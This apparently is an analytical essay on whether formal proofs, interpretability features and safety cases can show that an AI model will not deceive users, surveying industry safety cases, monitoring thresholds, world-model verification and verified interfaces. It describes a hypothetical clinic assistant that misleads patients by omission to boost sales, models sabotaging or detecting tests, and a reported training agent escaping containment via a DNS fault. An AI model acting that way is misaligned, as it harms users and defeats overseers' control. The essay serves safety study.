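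Premise 3 failed because D did not include questions with a web page attached. The feature still worked, so a monitor that computed F during each live conversation could have caught this lie without any theorem. A gate that rejected inputs outside D would have prevented it. Intel's engineers did something similar when they turned their assumptions about the rest of the chip into automatic checks.

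In the other case, a clinic's assistant accepts only inputs in D, and F rises whenever the model states something that contradicts its own information. A patient asks about a food supplement that the clinic sells. Every sentence of the reply is true, but the reply omits that the supplement interferes with the patient's medicine, because training rewarded the model for sales and it learned to leave out whatever might put a buyer off. The patient is misled even though F stays low, the theorem is true, and its domain covers every input the assistant accepts.

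Here premise 5 is false, because F does not read the part of the network that determines what to omit. The team might answer that an omission isn't deception. The argument would then hold, but the patient, who read "will not deceive its users" in the ordinary sense, would have less reason to care about the conclusion.

### What laboratories do with evidence from inside their models

AI companies increasingly use safety cases, a format borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to explain why they think a model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The six-line argument above could be part of a safety case.

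In 2024, Anthropic's Roger Grosse explored a similar question in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which discusses how a company could argue that a model possibly capable of catastrophic harm will not sabotage the tests and monitors meant to control it. One of the sketches relies on interpretability. Researchers would use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to find features that indicate, for example, an intention to carry out a harmful plan. They would also turn features up and down to see whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. To check the tools, one group would deliberately train misaligned models and another would try to detect them.

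The company would then monitor these "features of high concern" while the model was in use. If they activated more than a handful of times, it would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. Like the invented theorem, this rule uses a threshold on a feature, but it applies to actual conversations rather than to a domain chosen in advance, so it does not need premise 3. It does not need premise 2 either if the monitor reads the deployed model itself. It still needs premises 4 and 5, and both attracted objections.

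Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such a feature. An autoencoder learns only features that occur in its training data, but a feature of high concern should almost never activate in a model fit for release. Researchers could look for it in an earlier version of the model, in transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, or in a model they have prompted or altered to behave badly. These methods work only if the feature means the same thing in the released model. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers might find enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. Grosse replied that the problem was open, and that a rule might need to combine features, such as "harmful intent is active and attribution to a fictional character is not".

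Other readers questioned premise 5, because a model might commit sabotage through a combination of features that nobody had thought to watch, or through a mechanism that features describe badly. Grosse had already written that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". He also considered a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world probably infeasible.

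When Anthropic tried to write a full safety case in 2025, it said it had never completed one and knew of no other developer that had. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes six months of work on Claude Opus 4 that drew on hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophe. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the finished report used no interpretability, and its evidence was "fuzzy", so the company had to judge how much weight to give each piece.

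Interpretability evidence also appears in the system cards that companies publish with their models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) notes that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced interpretability audits. *White-Box Interpretability* describes how, for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and used gradients to estimate which features had influenced the model's behaviour. This evidence helps explain why the model did something, but it does not guarantee what the model will do. It also depends on a version of premise 2, because the company trained the autoencoder on a snapshot from partway through the model's later training.

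Anthropic bases its overall judgements on a wider mix of evidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cites alignment audits, monitoring and security controls, and its belief that the model is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, considers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and model abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning opaquely.

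OpenAI is at an earlier stage with safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), lists four layers of protection:

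- training that makes the model behave as its developers intend,
- limits on the files, tools and networks it can reach,
- safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and
- monitoring, with people ready to intervene.

The company does not yet think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it depends mainly on containment and monitoring.

An incident in September 2026 showed why several layers of protection are useful. An agent in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it used a DNS fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Although the containment assumption was false, the monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later.

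If four independent layers each miss 5% of dangerous actions, about six in a million get past all four. Real layers are less independent, since a model that can fool one may be able to fool another. The deductive argument, by contrast, fails if even one premise is false.

None of these safety cases or system cards appears to rely on a formal proof about the inside of a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring, adversarial auditing and fixed sets of tests. Evidence from model internals may become more important, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the interpretability company Goodfire as one of four outside groups that examine its models and safeguards.

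Alignment claims that rest on empirical evidence instead of a proof also need bridge premises. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, objects to broad claims about alignment based on scores in simulated everyday tasks, and asks companies to write "better on the evals" if that is what they mean.

### Guarantees about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing alone cannot establish that a powerful system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. A model might also detect a test and behave differently outside it. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

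Their proposal has three parts. A world model W describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification φ states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to establish, for an AI system A, something like

the probability of φ, according to W, when A acts, is at least 1 − δ

where δ is the risk that society will accept. W has the same role as the facts about the environment in Jackson's schema. The network can remain unreadable, because the claim concerns what its outputs do. Premises 4 and 5 disappear, and two others take their place: that W is accurate enough, and that φ captures what people mean by safe.

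Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 4, a logical formula uses neural networks to recognise concepts that nobody can define by hand. Someone then has to show that the recogniser for "harm" responds to harm, which again raises a question similar to the one in premise 4.

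Andrew Dickson's doubts concern W. Engineers use formal models of physical systems, but they treat the results as estimates. Dickson argues that advocates have mostly promised guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce a dangerous pathogen. An estimate that it will produce one 1% of the time is much less interesting. Nobody has proved such a guarantee for a real-world machine of comparable complexity, so he thinks people should start out sceptical.

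Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to objections of this kind. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose W is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is honest, but it can be a weak guarantee. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, it comes to about 37%.

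Their second reply is that an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans only if its world is predictable enough to plan in, so a good enough world model must be possible. That seems right, but the model could exist in a form that only the AI can use, and a guarantee needs one that people can check. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a model of human behaviour may have to trade readability against accuracy. They suggest letting the model allow a range of human behaviour and requiring safety for all of it. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain, since in a wide enough range somebody will misuse almost any output.

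The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The seL4 Foundation's published list of assumptions shows the value of doing so. But an explicit assumption may still be false, and for DNA synthesis the assumptions that matter are biological. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

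Dalrymple and colleagues disagree with Dickson less than it first appears. They count bounds on probabilities, and even estimates that converge on such a bound, as guarantees, and Dickson does not object to rough estimates. They still disagree about how small δ can get for an open-ended system before doubts about W outweigh it.

Narrower systems avoid much of this. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests letting an unverified network drive and putting simple, proved code between it and the controls, so that the car cannot break certain rules. If every car on the road follows the rules, accidents happen only when a sensor is wrong. The proof does not show that the network drives well, and it relies on an assumption about sensors of the kind that failed at Warsaw. But engineers can at least state the rules for driving, while no one has a similar list for an assistant that talks to people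 about anything.

### Bounded proofs, estimates and ordinary programs

Neel Somani, whose experiments produced the verified circuit with three edges, has argued that interpretability should aim at debugging. On this view, a researcher should be able to trace a fault to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and certify that the fault is gone without damage elsewhere. Claims that something is impossible, or that a repair changes nothing else, are universal, so testing a sample of prompts cannot establish them. Somani therefore wants formal proofs, though only over bounded domains, and compares this to work on web browsers, where engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

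This position deliberately gives up premise 3, so it does not support the announcement about the deployed model. But it does address premise 5, because Somani wants the verifier to search D for cases where the behaviour occurs while the supposed mechanism is inactive. The search works for closing quotation marks because a program can recognise that behaviour, but for deception it would need a formula that identifies a deceptive answer.

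Statistical evidence is also more useful for debugging than Somani acknowledges. Programmers rely on tests to fix most software, and a change that removes a fault across 10,000 varied prompts is useful. The argument for proof is stronger when someone is trying to defeat the fix, because they need only one prompt that the tests missed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers proof the wrong standard for large networks because of worst-case errors. Proving that those errors are small would require proving that the parts of the network do not interact in a structured way that makes them large, and mathematicians find it very hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though mathematicians expect it.

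ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation. It assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, gives a best estimate on that basis, and changes the estimate when someone points out more. To compare explanations, ARC adds up two quantities measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations. With no explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three times out of four on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and the total falls to

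1 + 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits

The lower half of the circuit computes exactly the opposite of the upper half, so for every input one of the two is true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits in all and leaves nothing unexplained. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but in general it need not be. For the transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, estimates from a heuristic explanation were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds were.

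In the six-line argument, such an estimate would replace premise 1. It could cover a larger model and a wider domain than a proof, but without a proof's certainty. It would not support premise 4, and relying on the default assumption for premise 5 is risky because a hidden route to deception is a structure that nobody has pointed out. ARC recognizes this risk and expects to have to build its explanations while the model trains, partly to account for backdoors. It hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make the conclusion robust, but someone would have to decide how much searching is enough, which a proof does not require.

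Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, has no interest in proving an AI "correct" against a specification of alignment, because he expects a powerful optimiser would exploit any formula for human values. He also regards compact proofs as close to a negative result, because even for toy transformers the computation they require grows almost as fast as the cube of the model's width. He would rather prove things about ordinary programs, such as the software that protects remote logins, so that a hostile AI has fewer holes to use. An AI could also work behind a verified interface, where it may act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its overseers.

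The record of verified software supports Dougherty's plan, since proofs have kept implementation errors out of the code they cover. It also shows that these proofs rely on bridge premises, as he accepts. He treats verification as one layer of defence and expects that a superintelligent system could still escape through a side channel, such as the timing of its computations. But the plan doesn't answer the original question. A verified interface can limit what an AI's programs do to a computer, but an assistant that deceives its users does so in ordinary sentences, for which nobody has a specification.

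### Would cheaper proofs be enough?

Dougherty's complaint about the resources proofs require suggests instead that the main bottleneck is scaling the proofs, and that specifications can wait. Compact proofs are considerable evidence for this, since they were hard to scale even though their specification, picking the largest of four numbers, fits on one line. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will make proofs much easier to find, which would help most if scaling were the main obstacle.

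We can test the diagnosis by imagining each difficulty solved without the other. Suppose a prover could instantly settle any formal statement about a network. Or suppose provers stay as they are, but somebody finds a feature F that rises above t whenever the model deceives anyone, by any means.

| Premise | If proofs were free | If F tracked all deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1. F stays below t on D | Settled either way | Provable only for small D |
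| 2. M is the deployed model | Mostly settled, by using the deployed weights | No help |
| 3. D covers deployment | Mostly settled, by using every text the model accepts | No help |
| 4. F rises with deception | No help | Settled |
| 5. There is no other route | No help | Settled |

The free prover cannot help with premises 4 and 5 because it needs a formula for "M deceives the user on input x". Call this formula Dec(x). If the team had it, they could ask the prover to show directly that

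for all x in D: not Dec(x)

and would have no use for F. The feature is in the argument only as a substitute for a definition that nobody has.

If the team had a perfect F but only ordinary provers, it would have no theorem about deployment. It could still compute F during every conversation and withhold any answer for which F crossed the threshold. For most purposes, this would be nearly as good as a proof. A theorem would add something where a monitor cannot act in time, or where thieves run a copy of the model without the monitor.

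For claims about deception, then, the scaling diagnosis is wrong, or at least it puts the easier problem first. It does better with properties that people already know how to write down. "The model never prints this password" is a formula about outputs, and what stops anyone proving it for a large model is the cost. (Even this formula is too weak if the model can print the password backwards.)

Faster proofs would also improve specifications indirectly, as the work of proving seL4 correct did. A team could try hundreds of versions of F, t and D, and the prover would return a prompt for each failure. Someone would still have to read the model's answer to that prompt and decide whether it was deceptive.
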